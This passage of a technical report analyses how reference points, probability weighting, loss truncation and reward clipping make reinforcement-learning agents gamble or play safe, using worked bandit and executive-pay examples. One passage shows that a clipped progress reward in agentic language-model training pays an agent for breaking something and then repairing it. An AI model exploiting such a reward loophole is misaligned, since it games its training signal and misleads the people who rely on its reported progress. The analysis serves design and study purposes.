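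A designer can keep the fear of rare disasters without the attraction to rare prizes by choosing a convex w for gains, one that starts shallow and steepens. Such a function never exceeds p. For a gamble X whose outcomes all lie above the floor, this gives

CPT value of X ≤ E[v(X)] ≤ v(E[X])

The first step holds because w lowers the probability of reaching any given level of return, and the second is Jensen's inequality. The agent therefore never gives up average return to gamble, as in the floor result. Randomising does not help it either. Mixing two policies averages their probabilities of reaching each level of return. Because w is convex, the mixture's value is at most the average of the two policies' values, so the better policy alone does at least as well. Lepel and Barakat leave open whether any weights besides the identity always allow an optimal policy without randomness. By this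 argument, convex weights do when every outcome is a gain.

One of the functions in their experiments has this shape:

w(x) = 0.5x  if x ≤ 0.9

w(x) = 5.5x − 4.5  otherwise

A cautious weighting function might count a 1% chance of the best outcome as 0.5% and a 1% chance of the worst as 5.5%. In one simulation, agents trained with cautious, neutral and risk-seeking weighting functions bought and sold electricity for a house with solar panels and a battery. Selling heavily in the afternoon, when the price peaks, risks having to buy power back at night. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the cautious agent kept its battery charged until late in the day and had the least severe bad outcomes. The risk-seeking agent sold aggressively and did best in its good outcomes, while the neutral agent had the best average. The experiment covers only one simulated house, but it shows that a designer can change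 risk-taking substantially through the weights alone.

Convex weights do not describe people, who also overweight rare prizes. An agent meant to predict or reproduce human choices therefore needs the same preference for long shots, and removing it with a reference point or a convex function would make the model less accurate.

### An environment that makes a plain maximiser look prospect-theoretic

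The task itself can also lead an agent to gamble. In the previous section's example from Chen, a risk-neutral agent gambled when it was about to hit a catastrophe. In the general model, the safe action raises or lowers the state S by any fixed amount, and the risky action raises S with probability p and lowers it otherwise.

Chen distinguishes decline, the earlier example, where both actions lower S on average and the risky one lowers it more, from growth, where both raise S on average and the risky one raises it more. In one growth example, the safe action gains 1, while the risky action has a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The discount factor is 0.95 and the catastrophe penalty is 100. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the agent refuses it in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a loss of 30 would end the task.

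In this growth example the best achievable return from each state, V(S), has the S-shape of prospect theory's curve. In the cautious zone the agent climbs one state per step until it reaches S = 30, so

V(S) = 20 + 0.95^(30 − S) × (V(30) − 20)

The 20 is what the agent would earn by repeating the safe action forever. Each state closer to 30 multiplies the remaining term by 1/0.95, so V is convex, getting steeper as S rises. Further from the catastrophe, each extra bit of distance adds less safety, so V is concave.

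Chen's agent resembles a prospect-theoretic agent less than it seems to. A prospect-theoretic agent gambles where its value curve is convex, but Chen's agent plays safe where V is convex, because a loss would take it out of the convex region and into the catastrophe. In decline, V is a step function whose steps shrink with distance from the catastrophe. It is concave overall and has no convex region, yet the agent gambles in the lowest states, so convexity in V does not cause the gambling.

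Chen's agent also appears to be loss-averse. To measure this, Chen divides the fall in V after a losing gamble by the rise in V after a winning one. Far from the catastrophe the agent in the growth regime always takes the risky action, and its shortfall from the return it could earn with no catastrophe, U(S), satisfies

U(S) = γ[p U(S + win) + (1 − p) U(S − loss)]

where γ is the discount factor. The shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per state, so trying U(S) = Cρ^S turns this into an equation for a single number, z = ρ^win. With b standing for the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, Chen's theorem gives the ratio far from the catastrophe as

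(z^(−b) − 1) / (1 − z), where γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−b)] = 1 and 0 < z < 1

Even when wins and losses are the same size (b = 1), p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95 give a ratio of 2.14, close to the λ of 2.25 usually attributed to people. The ratio is 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. A designer who estimated λ from an agent's learned values could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is loss-averse. The formula matched the exact solutions of 343 growth environments with a median error of 0.14%.

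### Why no reference point removes it

For a plain maximiser, moving the reference point x0 only shifts all of V up or down by the same amount. The steps and bends in V stay where they were, so the agent's choices don't change.

Also giving the agent a prospect-theoretic curve does not solve the designer's problem in the decline example, where the safe action returns about −95,016 and the gamble returns either −95,050 or about −81,464. The previous section showed this at S = 10 for a reference point at the floor. The table below extends the result to every possible position of x0, with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and no probability weighting.

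| Position of x0 | Why the agent gambles |
|---|---|
| At or above −81,464 | Every outcome is a loss, and the convex curve adds to the pull of a better average |
| Between −95,050 and −81,464 | The possible recovery of about 13,550 outweighs an extra loss of 34 |
| At or below −95,050 | Every outcome is a gain, and the curve is too gentle to offset the better average |

Lowering x0 further only brings the agent closer to the plain maximiser, which gambles here.

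Raising the penalty for catastrophe strengthens the incentive to gamble. The safe action leads to the penalty on the next step, while a win postpones it by three steps, so the value of winning grows with the size of the penalty. In this state, the safe action becomes better only if the penalty falls from 100,000 to below about 357. Adding an action that lets the agent stop before the catastrophe would be more practical, since the agent gambles only because every alternative leads to catastrophe.

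### How far the result extends

Chen solved 495 parameter settings exactly and then tested whether the pattern holds with learning and noise. An agent that learned by trial and error over 500,000 episodes, without knowing the transition probabilities, reproduced the cautious zone in growth and the gambling zone in decline. Its estimated values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in growth and 1.00 in decline. Both zones remained under random disturbances of up to half the size of a loss. These disturbances changed the loss-aversion ratio by at most 9.6%, and by at most 0.41% when they affected only the safe action.

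All of these environments have one dimension, two actions and one catastrophe. Chen lists continuous actions, partly hidden states and deep reinforcement learning as future work, so the evidence does not yet cover the kind of agent a designer is likely to train. The agent also gambles only when the environment is declining. If a safe action holds S steady or raises it, the agent can take that action instead, and in a growing environment the same mechanism makes it more cautious than its average reward would suggest.

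Chen claims only that a catastrophe is sufficient to produce such behaviour, not that it is the sole cause or that this account replaces prospect theory. Reference dependence, probability weighting and framing "remain outside the model", so a trained agent could gamble because of these as well as to avoid a catastrophe. A designer can separate the two causes by ending the loss bandit after one choice. A plain maximiser then has no future to protect and takes the sure −2, so an agent that still gambles is distorting the outcomes or their probabilities.

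## Does guaranteeing a minimum payoff prevent gambling or encourage it?

A designer can guarantee a minimum payoff by leaving the returns unchanged and setting x0 at the lowest return the task can produce, as in the floor result. The agent still receives less for a worse outcome. The designer can also truncate the payoff at some level k. The agent then receives k whenever the true return is lower, so it has no reason to avoid the worst outcomes below k. Economists call this limited liability when it protects a person or a firm, and reinforcement-learning researchers do something similar when they clip rewards.

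### How truncation makes gambling pay

An agent with a truncated payoff receives max(k, x) instead of x. Its average payoff from a gamble X is

E[max(k, X)] = E[X] + E[max(k − X, 0)]

The last term is the average amount by which X falls short of k, which the designer still bears even though the agent does not.

Suppose the designer truncates the loss bandit's payoffs at −3. The gamble now pays −3 or 0, an average of −1.5, while the sure arm still pays −2. A risk-neutral agent, which maximises average return, will therefore gamble, although the gamble's true average is still −2.5. It starts to gamble once the floor k is above −4. The agent needs no reference point to behave this way, because max(k, x) is flat below k and rises above it, and is therefore convex.

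Setting the reference point x0 at the cut-off partly counteracts this, because the value function is concave above x0. In the table, x0 and k change together, with α = 0.6 and no probability weighting.

| Cut-off k, with x0 = k | Risk-neutral choice | Felt value of sure −2 | Felt value of gamble | Prospect-theoretic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (never binds) | Sure −2 | 1.93 | 1.31 | Sure −2 |
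| −4 | Indifferent | 1.52 | 1.15 | Sure −2 |
| −3 | Gamble | 1.00 | 0.97 | Sure −2 |
| −2.5 | Gamble | 0.66 | 0.87 | Gamble |

The prospect-theoretic agent switches to the gamble once k rises to about −2.92. With α = 0.88 the curve bends less and the agent switches at about −3.67, so it would already gamble at k = −3.

Lowering x0 below the cut-off makes matters worse. The next table keeps the cut-off at −3 and moves only x0, with λ = 2.5.

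| Reference point x0 | Sure −2 | −3 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.79 | −2.42 | Gamble |
| −1.5 | −1.65 | −0.96 | Gamble |
| −2 | 0 | −0.49 | Sure −2 |
| −2.5 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Sure −2 |
| −3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Sure −2 |
| −3.5 | 1.28 | 1.39 | Gamble |
| −5 | 1.93 | 2.07 | Gamble |

Without truncation, any reference point x0 below about −1.15 keeps the agent safe in this bandit. With payoffs cut off at −3, only values between about −3.01 and −1.92 do. Inside that band, the truncated outcome of −3 is a loss, or very nearly one, and loss aversion or the steep start of the gain curve discourages the gamble. Below the band, the agent is almost risk-neutral, so it takes the truncated gamble even though it would refuse the original one.

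Any cut-off that outcomes can fall below is unsafe for some choices. Suppose k and x0 are both −3, and the agent must choose between a sure −3 and an even chance of −13 or −2.9. The sure payoff has a felt value of 0 and the gamble has a felt value of about 0.13, so the agent accepts a gamble that averages −7.95. It would accept even if the bad outcome were −1,000. With the convex loss region alone, an agent gives up only a limited amount of average return, and truncation removes that limit.

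### The case for capping losses: de Meza and Webb

Some economists nevertheless recommend protecting managers from losses to prevent reckless gambles. In *Incentive Design under Loss Aversion*, De Meza and Webb (2006) ask why companies so often reward executives for success without fining them for failure. Fixed pay plus stock options has this form, since an option pays out only when the share price exceeds a set level, the strike price.

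In their model, a chief executive with income Y and reference income Y_R has utility

U(Y) − Z − effort

where Z = 0 if Y is above Y_R, and Z = g(U(Y_R) − U(Y)) otherwise

U is an ordinary concave utility and g is the extra pain of falling short. Risk-neutral owners cannot see the executive's effort, only the company's performance, which tends to be better when effort is high. They choose the cheapest pay schedule that the executive will accept and that makes high effort worthwhile. Pay rises with performance everywhere if the executive is not loss-averse, but loss aversion may add a flat stretch at Y_R, because each dollar cut from pay below Y_R hurts so much that the owners must add several dollars elsewhere to keep the executive.

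In a numerical example, modest loss aversion is enough to make it optimal to pay the same for middling and low performance. Performance is high, middling or low with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under high effort, and 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35 under low effort. Without loss aversion, the cheapest schedule pays 13, 9.6 and 6.7, and costs the owners 9.73 on average. If the reference income is the median income and losses weigh 21% more than gains, paying 14.8, 8.1 and 8.1 becomes optimal, at an average cost of about 9.8. If the reference income is fixed in advance at 8.1, losses must weigh 54% more than gains for that schedule to be optimal. Both thresholds are well below the factor of two or more that de Meza and Webb cite from experiments.

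When utility is convex below the reference income Y_R, as in prospect theory, they find that the owners should never pay an amount strictly between Y_R and the lowest legal income. The executive would prefer a lottery between those two amounts to a sure payment with the same mean, so the owners could provide the same utility at a lower expected cost by using the lottery. The best schedule either pays Y_R in all the worst states or pays the legal minimum there and then jumps to Y_R. The second form works like fixed pay with a threat of dismissal.

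In the next step of the model, the executive can gamble. After choosing effort, the executive learns that performance will be poor and can take an action that lowers the company's expected value. The action might lift performance above the median, but performance collapses if it fails. Under share-based pay, the executive is already in the loss region, where utility is convex, and may want to gamble to recover. Under the option, income stays at Y_R whether performance is poor or disastrous, so the executive never enters that region.

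In their example, an executive who expects to end 10 below Y_R can take an action that either restores Y_R or leaves the executive 20 below it. With a 0.6 chance of failure, the action lowers the expected outcome by 2. If α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, an executive paid in shares still prefers to gamble, because gambling has a felt value of −9.05 and doing nothing has a felt value of −9.95. The option pays Y_R in every case, so even a small effort cost deters the executive.

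### Why the protection can backfire

The example depends on success bringing the executive back only to Y_R. If success brings more than that, the option becomes what de Meza and Webb call "a one-way bet", because the executive shares the gain and none of the loss. Suppose that success leaves income h above Y_R, that doing nothing leaves it d below, and that failure, with probability q, leaves it w below. With this report's value function and the same h under both contracts, the executive's gain from gambling is

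shares: (1 − q)h^α + λ(d^α − q w^α)

option: (1 − q)h^α

The option therefore reduces the temptation only if q(w/d)^α is less than 1, meaning that an executive paid in shares would gamble just to get back to Y_R. With q = 0.6, d = 10 and w = 20, this requires α below about 0.74. If h = 4, the gamble still lowers the average, and the gains before any effort cost are as follows.

| Contract | α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 | α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 |
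|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1.82 | −0.42 |
| Option | 0.92 | 1.35 |

In the left column, when the effort cost is between 0.92 and 1.82, the executive refuses the gamble under the option but takes it under shares. In the right column, which uses the common estimates for people, the executive refuses the gamble under shares but takes it under the option. The option in the pay example also raises top pay from 13 to 14.8 to preserve the incentive to work, which would make success more attractive.

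Their formal result is only that convexity in the loss region adds more to the appeal of a gamble under shares than under options. They leave open which contract produces more risk-taking overall. The argument also relies on the executive incurring a penalty for gambling. A software agent usually incurs none, so it would gamble under the option in both columns. A designer could add a penalty for risky actions, but would have to subtract it after truncating the payoff, or the truncation would cancel it.

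The opposing argument, that a guaranteed minimum encourages gambling, comes from the economics of limited liability. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet study a risk-averse firm that chooses how much to invest in a risky project. They find that limited liability always increases the firm's optimal exposure to risk. When the firm's value is below some positive threshold, it gambles on recovery by investing as much as it can.

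A small example shows how a cautious firm reaches that point. Suppose its utility is the square root of its final wealth, which cannot fall below zero, and it may stake up to 10 on an even bet that either returns a profit of 0.8 per unit staked or loses the stake. The bet loses money on average, so a firm that had to cover its losses would refuse. With limited liability, a firm with wealth W compares a utility of √W from not betting with an expected utility of ½√(W + 8) from staking 10, and stakes the full 10 whenever W is below about 2.67. At W = 1, its creditors would lose 9 if the bet failed. The firm's utility is the value function with α = 0.5 and x0 = 0, so its reference point is exactly at its cut-off.

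People also take more risk under limited liability for reasons other than the payoffs. In a laboratory experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (*Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, 2019) attribute more than one-third of the increase in investment to motivated beliefs, meaning that people come to believe what suits them. An agent with accurate probabilities would not show that part of the increase, but it would still show the rest.

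### Ross on fee schedules

Stephen Ross's 2004 paper *Compensation, Incentives and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, which de Meza and Webb summarise, helps explain why the two arguments can both be right. Ross asks how a fee schedule changes a manager's appetite for risk, and finds that an option does not always increase it. If f(x) is the pay for a return x, and A is the absolute risk aversion of the manager's own utility, the chain rule gives the risk aversion toward x as

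A(f(x)) f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

Ross separates three effects, each corresponding to a part of this expression. The convexity effect is the term −f″/f′, which makes the manager more willing to take risks where the schedule curves upward. The translation effect comes from A(f(x)), because the schedule moves the manager to a higher or lower point on the utility curve. The magnification effect comes from f′(x), which scales how much of each gain or loss reaches the manager.

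Adding a constant b to every payoff produces only the translation effect. For an agent with a fixed reference point, this is the same as lowering x0 by b, which stopped the gambling in the loss bandit. Truncation at k produces only the convexity effect, concentrated at k, because payoffs above k don't change. An option that guarantees the reference income produces both effects, and its flat portion also reduces the magnification effect.

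Whether a guarantee prevents or encourages gambling depends on how much it raises the agent's usual payoffs compared with how much of the loss from a failed gamble it removes. It prevents gambling if it lifts the agent out of a strongly convex loss region and if gambles have little upside or a substantial penalty. It encourages gambling if the agent would not have gambled without it, if success brings a large reward, or if failures could otherwise fall far below the guaranteed minimum.

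Evidence from executive pay does not settle the matter, because observed contracts fit both a theory in which protection from losses encourages risk-taking and one in which it makes up for a dislike of losses. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang (2017), in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, model shareholders who want a risk-averse chief executive to take more risk. The best contract in their model also protects the executive from losses in bad outcomes, and it matches the pay of 1,707 executives much better than a model without risk-taking incentives. But according to Review of Finance's summary of the paper, earlier work explains the use of options in executive pay by realistic levels of loss aversion.

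### An AI agent with a limited budget

A task can also truncate an agent's losses even if no one designed it to. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must stop when its budget b reaches zero. Because the agent cannot lose more than b, its effective reward is max(−b, R), where R is the true reward. The human it works for may still have to bear any loss beyond b.

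One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A very dissatisfied user gives a reward of −100, a dissatisfied user −20 and a satisfied user 10. A moderate answer has a 10% chance of −20 and otherwise earns 10, an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 5% chance of −100 and otherwise earns 10, an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, and it picks the detailed answer. It does the same in the last round whenever its budget is below 50.

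An agent that runs out of budget with rounds remaining also loses the rewards from those rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this can make it more cautious than its average reward would suggest. That caution does not help at a budget of 10, where either bad outcome ends the conversation. The detailed answer is less likely to lead to a bad outcome, so it beats the moderate answer however many rounds remain.

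### Reward clipping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers often clip rewards to make training stable. The best-known case is DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games with every reward clipped to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that reward sizes differed greatly between games. In Pong, rewards are already −1 or 1, but eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn up to 1,600, which DQN counted as 1. Clipping makes the agent maximise how often it receives rewards rather than their sum, and van Hasselt and colleagues report that this can lead to "qualitatively different policies of behavior".

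This clipping makes a risk-neutral agent choose as prospect theory predicts in the two bandits. In the gain bandit, the sure 2 becomes 1 and the gamble becomes 1 or 0, so the agent takes the sure arm. In the loss bandit, the sure −2 becomes −1 and the gamble becomes −1 or 0, so the agent gambles. Among Lepel and Barakat's agents, only the one trained on the CPT value switched from the sure arm to the gamble in this way. Like prospect theory's value function, the clipped reward is concave above zero and convex below it, but it has no loss aversion. Clipping rewards symmetrically in effect sets a reference point at zero on every step.

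Reward clipping persisted because it often worked. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of size suits the design of many Atari games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a baseline agent trained on 57 games at once reached a median of nearly 60% of human performance with clipping, and close to 0% without it. But as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, an agent trained on clipped rewards cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones.

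If the scale of the rewards is the only problem, a designer can rescale them instead. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which shifts and scales the network's learning targets and adjusts its last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. In the 57-game test, an agent using Pop-Art reached 110% with clipping and 101% without clipping. Rescaling also works with a reference point, because dividing every reward and x0 by the same positive constant multiplies all felt values by one factor, so no choice changes.

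Clipping is also used in training language models. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step by the change in a progress score between 0 and 1, and usually clips the change to between −0.3 and 0.3. Clipping can give an agent a net reward for breaking something and repairing it, which would earn nothing without clipping or discounting because the rewards would add up to the final score. In the paper's four-part example, with its decay parameter at 1, one error lowers the score from 1 to about 0.376, but clipping limits the penalty to 0.3. If the agent clears the error in one step and re-verifies the part in the next, it earns 0.3 and then 0.25, so it gains 0.25 overall although the score has only returned to 1.

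This calculation shows that the agents had an incentive, not that they learned to act on it, and their training also discounts and normalises the rewards. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the clipped reward preserves the best policy. Their method still improved the success rate by up to 10 percentage points in a simulated household task, so an imperfect clip can be useful.

### When truncation and a low reference point are compatible

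Truncation is safe when the cut-off is at or below every return the agent can produce, because it then changes nothing and the floor result applies. With a per-step clip, the designer must check each reward separately, since a floor on the clipped return is easy to find but does not limit the true return. For example, clipping each reward at −1 guarantees a clipped return of at least −H over H steps, and an agent with x0 = −H will not sacrifice average clipped return to gamble. But in the one-step loss bandit, where x0 would be −1, the agent still gambles because the gamble has a better average after clipping.

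A cut-off that changes some rewards is also acceptable if the rewards beyond it do not represent real harm. In *LongR* (2026), which trains language models to reason over long texts, the reward is a ratio that can become extremely negative. Cutting it off at −1 raised the overall score on a reading benchmark from 36.23% to 36.98%, with small gains in every subset. The test covered one model and measured accuracy rather than risk-taking. If the penalty represents harm, a cut-off removes a useful signal. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes this limitation in methods that cut off the reward of overlong answers, since they add no penalty for the extra length.

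Capping rewards at K is much safer than guaranteeing a minimum. The function min(K, x) is concave, so if the agent uses true probabilities and no payoff can fall below x0, it still never prefers a gamble to a sure payoff equal to the gamble's mean. The same survey describes a cap on step-by-step rewards that stops language models from collecting more reward by repeating or lengthening their answers. However, the agent ignores any improvement above K.

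A designer who has to truncate losses can use logs of the true returns to check whether truncation favors a worse policy. The designer first computes each policy's average shortfall below k. A risk-neutral agent prefers the worse policy when that policy's extra shortfall exceeds its deficit in true average return. In the assistant example, the detailed answer has an extra shortfall of 3.5 and a deficit of 2.5, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it. For a prospect-theoretic agent, the designer has to compare the felt values of the truncated returns instead, because the agent's caution above x0 can offset part of the difference.

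## Does the expected return work as a reference point?

A designer can set the reference point x0 at the average return E[R], rather than at a floor below every return, so that the agent treats a typical result as neutral. The average is easy to estimate from sampled episodes, whereas setting a floor requires knowing the worst case.

If the reference point is the expected return, any uncertain return R will sometimes count as a loss. R − E[R] averages zero, so if it were never negative, it would always be zero and R would be certain. The chance of a loss can be anywhere from very small to nearly 1. For example, a 1% chance of 30 and otherwise 0 averages 0.3 and falls below that 99% of the time, while a 99% chance of 1 and otherwise −300 averages −2.01 and falls below that 1% of the time.

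### Gambles that an average benchmark stops

An average return used as the reference point can still stop the agent from gambling in the loss bandit. Suppose the reference point x0 is −2.5, the average return of the gambling arm. With α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and no probability weighting, the sure −2 becomes a gain of 0.5, with a felt value of about 0.66. The gamble wins or loses 2.5 relative to x0, with a felt value of about −1.30, so the agent takes the sure arm.

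The difference from x0 = 0 is that the gamble now mixes a gain with a loss, and λ magnifies only the loss.

The same reasoning shows which gambles get through. Suppose the agent can have x0 for sure, which has a felt value of zero, or can take a gamble that wins g with probability p and loses l otherwise. It gambles if

p g^α > λ(1 − p) l^α

If the gamble's average is no better than x0, then pg is at most (1 − p)l. Combining the two conditions gives

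l/g > λ^(1/(1 − α))

The agent therefore gives up average return only on lopsided bets like those in the first section. The exact threshold is a ratio of 9.9 with these parameters and about 860 with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

### Benchmarks that are too high

This protection disappears if the benchmark comes from a better policy or an easier environment than the agent's own. Suppose the designer measures the average return of a baseline policy that always pulls a third arm, which always gives a reward of 0. Then x0 = 0, and an agent without the third arm faces the original loss bandit and gambles.

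If the benchmark is raised further, to x0 = 1, the agent takes the sure −2 again, because winning the gamble would still leave it below the benchmark. But it prefers an even chance of 1 or −6, with a felt value of −4.02, to the sure −2, with a felt value of −4.83, although that gamble also averages −2.5. A benchmark above every option makes the agent favour gambles large enough to reach it.

Sampling error can have the same effect. Suppose the baseline policy always gambles and the designer estimates its average from ten episodes. If two or fewer of them end in −5, the estimate is −1 or higher, which is above the threshold of about −1.15 where the agent starts to gamble. This happens with probability 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. An estimate that is too low is less dangerous because it moves x0 toward the floor, but it also makes the agent less cautious.

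Even an accurate expected return can become too high a reference point during an episode. If the reference point is x0 = 0 and the agent has collected −2 by the last step, it is below the reference point, whichever policy the expected return came from, and it will take the gamble for resurrection described in the first section. If returns are symmetric around their average, about half of all episodes end below it.

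People show a similar pattern when their prospects worsen. In the game show *Deal or No Deal*, a bank repeatedly offers contestants a sure amount for a suitcase with an unknown prize. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* cites an analysis by Thierry Post and colleagues, who found that contestants rejected better offers after bad news in the last few rounds. The contestants may still have been comparing the offers with what they had expected to win.

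### Rare, large losses

An agent can also be gambling badly while nearly all its outcomes are gains. Suppose a baseline policy always refuses bets and earns 0, so x0 = 0. The designer then offers the agent the bet from the start of this section, a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −300. Its felt value is

0.99 × 1 − 2.5 × 0.01 × 300^0.6 ≈ 0.99 − 0.77 = +0.22

The agent accepts, although the bet loses 2.01 on average. The convex loss curve flattens so much that a loss of 300 counts only about 31 times as much as a loss of 1.

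The agent would accept any loss up to about 460 at these odds. If the probability of the loss falls to one in a thousand, it accepts losses up to about 21,700, and the bet's average net loss at the limit rises from about 3.6 to about 20.7. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the agent refuses the original bet, whose felt value is about −2.41.

Probability weighting can reverse the result, as it did for the smaller bet in the first section. At η = 0.6, the bet's felt value falls to about −3.50. Whether weighting keeps protecting the agent as losses get rarer depends on η and α. For a small probability p, w(p) is close to p^η, so the largest average loss pL that the agent will accept for a near-certain gain of 1 is roughly

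λ^(−1/α) × p^(1 − η/α)

If η is smaller than α, this amount shrinks as p falls, and the agent becomes too cautious about rare disasters. If η is larger than α, the amount grows without limit. This is always the case with undistorted probabilities (η = 1) when the curve bends (α < 1). When η = α = 0.6, the amount stays near 0.22, so the agent refuses some bets with a good average.

A designer can also add the average return to the felt value. The bet then scores −2.01 + 0.22, or about −1.79, and the agent refuses it. This works less well for small stakes, because the felt value grows only as the 0.6 power of the stakes while the average grows in proportion to them. In the loss bandit with x0 = 0, the gamble still scores about 0.006 higher than the sure loss. With all payoffs ten times larger, the agent takes the sure loss.

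### The average under the agent's own policy

A designer without a baseline policy may want to use the agent's own average return instead. The simplest version scores each policy against that policy's average, but it fails badly because a certain return always equals its own average and so has a felt value of zero. Baillon and colleagues point out that a decision maker who uses each option as its own reference would be indifferent between a sure $1 and a sure $1,000.

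The problem is worse with the rare-loss bet. Measured against its own average of −2.01, the bet has a felt value of about +1.15, so the agent would prefer it to a sure 1,000.

Economists who study expectations as reference points avoid this by including ordinary utility. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give an outcome w, judged against a reference r, the utility

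u(w|r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

Here m is "consumption utility", the ordinary value of the outcome, and μ is "gain-loss utility", which has the same general shape as v. The reference is the whole probability distribution given by the person's rational expectations in the recent past, rather than its average. The model therefore compares each outcome with every outcome the person thought possible, weighted by its probability. It does not include probability weighting.

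A person's plans and expectations depend on each other, so Kőszegi and Rabin look for a *personal equilibrium*, a plan that the person would still want to follow after coming to expect it. If there are several, they assume the person picks the one with the highest utility, the *preferred personal equilibrium*. For decisions made long before the outcome, they use a *choice-acclimating* equilibrium, in which the person's choice also sets the reference point.

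In their insurance example, a person can pay $55 to avoid a 50% chance of paying $100, and the choice depends on what the person expected to pay. Someone who expected to pay nothing sees the $55 as a loss and declines the insurance. Someone who expected to pay the $55 sees declining as an even chance of gaining $55 or losing $45, and buys the insurance if losses weigh twice as much as gains. The premium is $5 more than the average loss, so a person who expects to pay it gives up $5 on average for certainty.

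An agent can also keep gambling because it expects to gamble. Suppose m(x) = x, μ is the value function with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, and the sure payoff in the loss bandit is changed to −2.4. The gamble still has the worse average, at −2.5.

| What the agent expects to do | Utility of sure −2.4 | Utility of −5 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure arm | −2.40 | −3.87 | Sure −2.4 |
| Gamble | −3.63 | −3.48 | Gamble |

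Choosing the sure arm and choosing the gamble are both personal equilibria. An agent that expects to gamble compares the sure −2.4 with a possible 0 and a possible −5. The loss relative to 0 feels larger than the gain relative to −5, so the sure arm is unattractive. Kőszegi and Rabin's selection rule would pick the sure arm, because expecting and choosing it gives higher utility than expecting and choosing the gamble. A learning agent has no such rule unless the designer adds one, so an agent that gambled early in training could come to expect the gamble and keep choosing it. This is a deduction from the model, and no experiment here tests it. With the original sure payoff of −2, choosing the sure arm is the only personal equilibrium.

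Scoring each option against its own expected return can even make the agent refuse an offer that cannot leave it worse off. Suppose value is linear in gains and losses, losses are weighted by λ = 2.5, and the agent is offered a 10% chance of a reward of 10, with no reward otherwise. The expected reward is 1, so the agent has a 10% chance of being 9 ahead of it and a 90% chance of being 1 behind. The gain-loss value is therefore 0.9 − 2.25 = −1.35. Adding the expected reward gives −0.35, which is less than the 0 it would get by declining, so it refuses.

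According to Baillon and colleagues, *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) shows that such refusals cannot occur when the gain-loss curve is made of two straight lines and λ is at most 2. Baillon and colleagues also note that a reference common to all the options never causes these refusals. A designer who uses the agent's average should therefore fix it before comparing policies and use the same value for all of them. Updating the average between rounds of training makes the reference move, which raises separate problems.

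Evidence that people use expectations in this way is mixed. Baillon and colleagues estimated that 20% of their participants used the option itself as the reference and 6% used its expected value, while 30% used the status quo and another 30% used the security level. Participants who chose a plainly worse option at least once were more likely to be in the two expectation groups. By contrast, Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, found that Kőszegi and Rabin's central predictions held up in an experiment and an exact replication once they allowed for differences in people's attitudes to gains and losses. The disagreement matters mainly to a designer who wants to model people, since an artificial agent can use whichever reference its designer chooses.

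### Comparing returns in the same episode

A designer with a simulator could run a baseline policy and the agent under the same random events and score the agent against the baseline's return in that episode. De Giorgi and Post (2008) analyse this kind of reference in *Loss Aversion with a State-dependent Reference Point*. They argue that a fund manager judged against a stock index should compare the portfolio with the index in the same period. A manager who copies the index then never has a loss. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, even a perfect copy has losses, because the portfolio's bad periods are also compared with the index's good ones.

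With this benchmark, an agent can avoid losses entirely, but only if its policy never does worse than the baseline in any episode. The benchmark can also make copying the baseline the best choice. Suppose the baseline gambles in the loss bandit, and the agent's gamble would use the same coin toss. Copying the baseline has a felt value of zero. The sure −2 is 3 better than the baseline's return half the time and 2 worse the other half, for a felt value of about −0.93. The agent therefore gambles, although it would not if its reference point were the baseline's average return of −2.5.

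In De Giorgi and Post's model, the agent can choose its own reference freely. Under fairly general conditions, it picks whatever maximises ordinary utility and takes that choice as its reference, so loss aversion no longer affects its behaviour. They illustrate this with US stock and Treasury bill returns from 1963 to 2008. Kőszegi and Rabin's preferred equilibrium favours bills, while the same-period comparison favours stocks, which had the higher average return.

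### The best sure payoff and the best worst case

The designer can avoid averages by using the best sure payoff among the options as the reference point x0. The ratio rule above then applies directly, because the agent can always get x0. In the loss bandit, x0 is then −2, and the agent takes the sure arm.

This reference also keeps the agent from taking a long shot that it would take with a floor as the reference. With α = 0.88, η = 0.61 and x0 = 0, the agent preferred a 1% chance of 30 to a sure 1. With x0 = 1 and λ = 2.25, failing to win counts as a loss of 1. If the same probability weighting applies to losses, the long shot has a felt value of about −0.98. The sure payoff has a felt value of 0, so the agent takes it.

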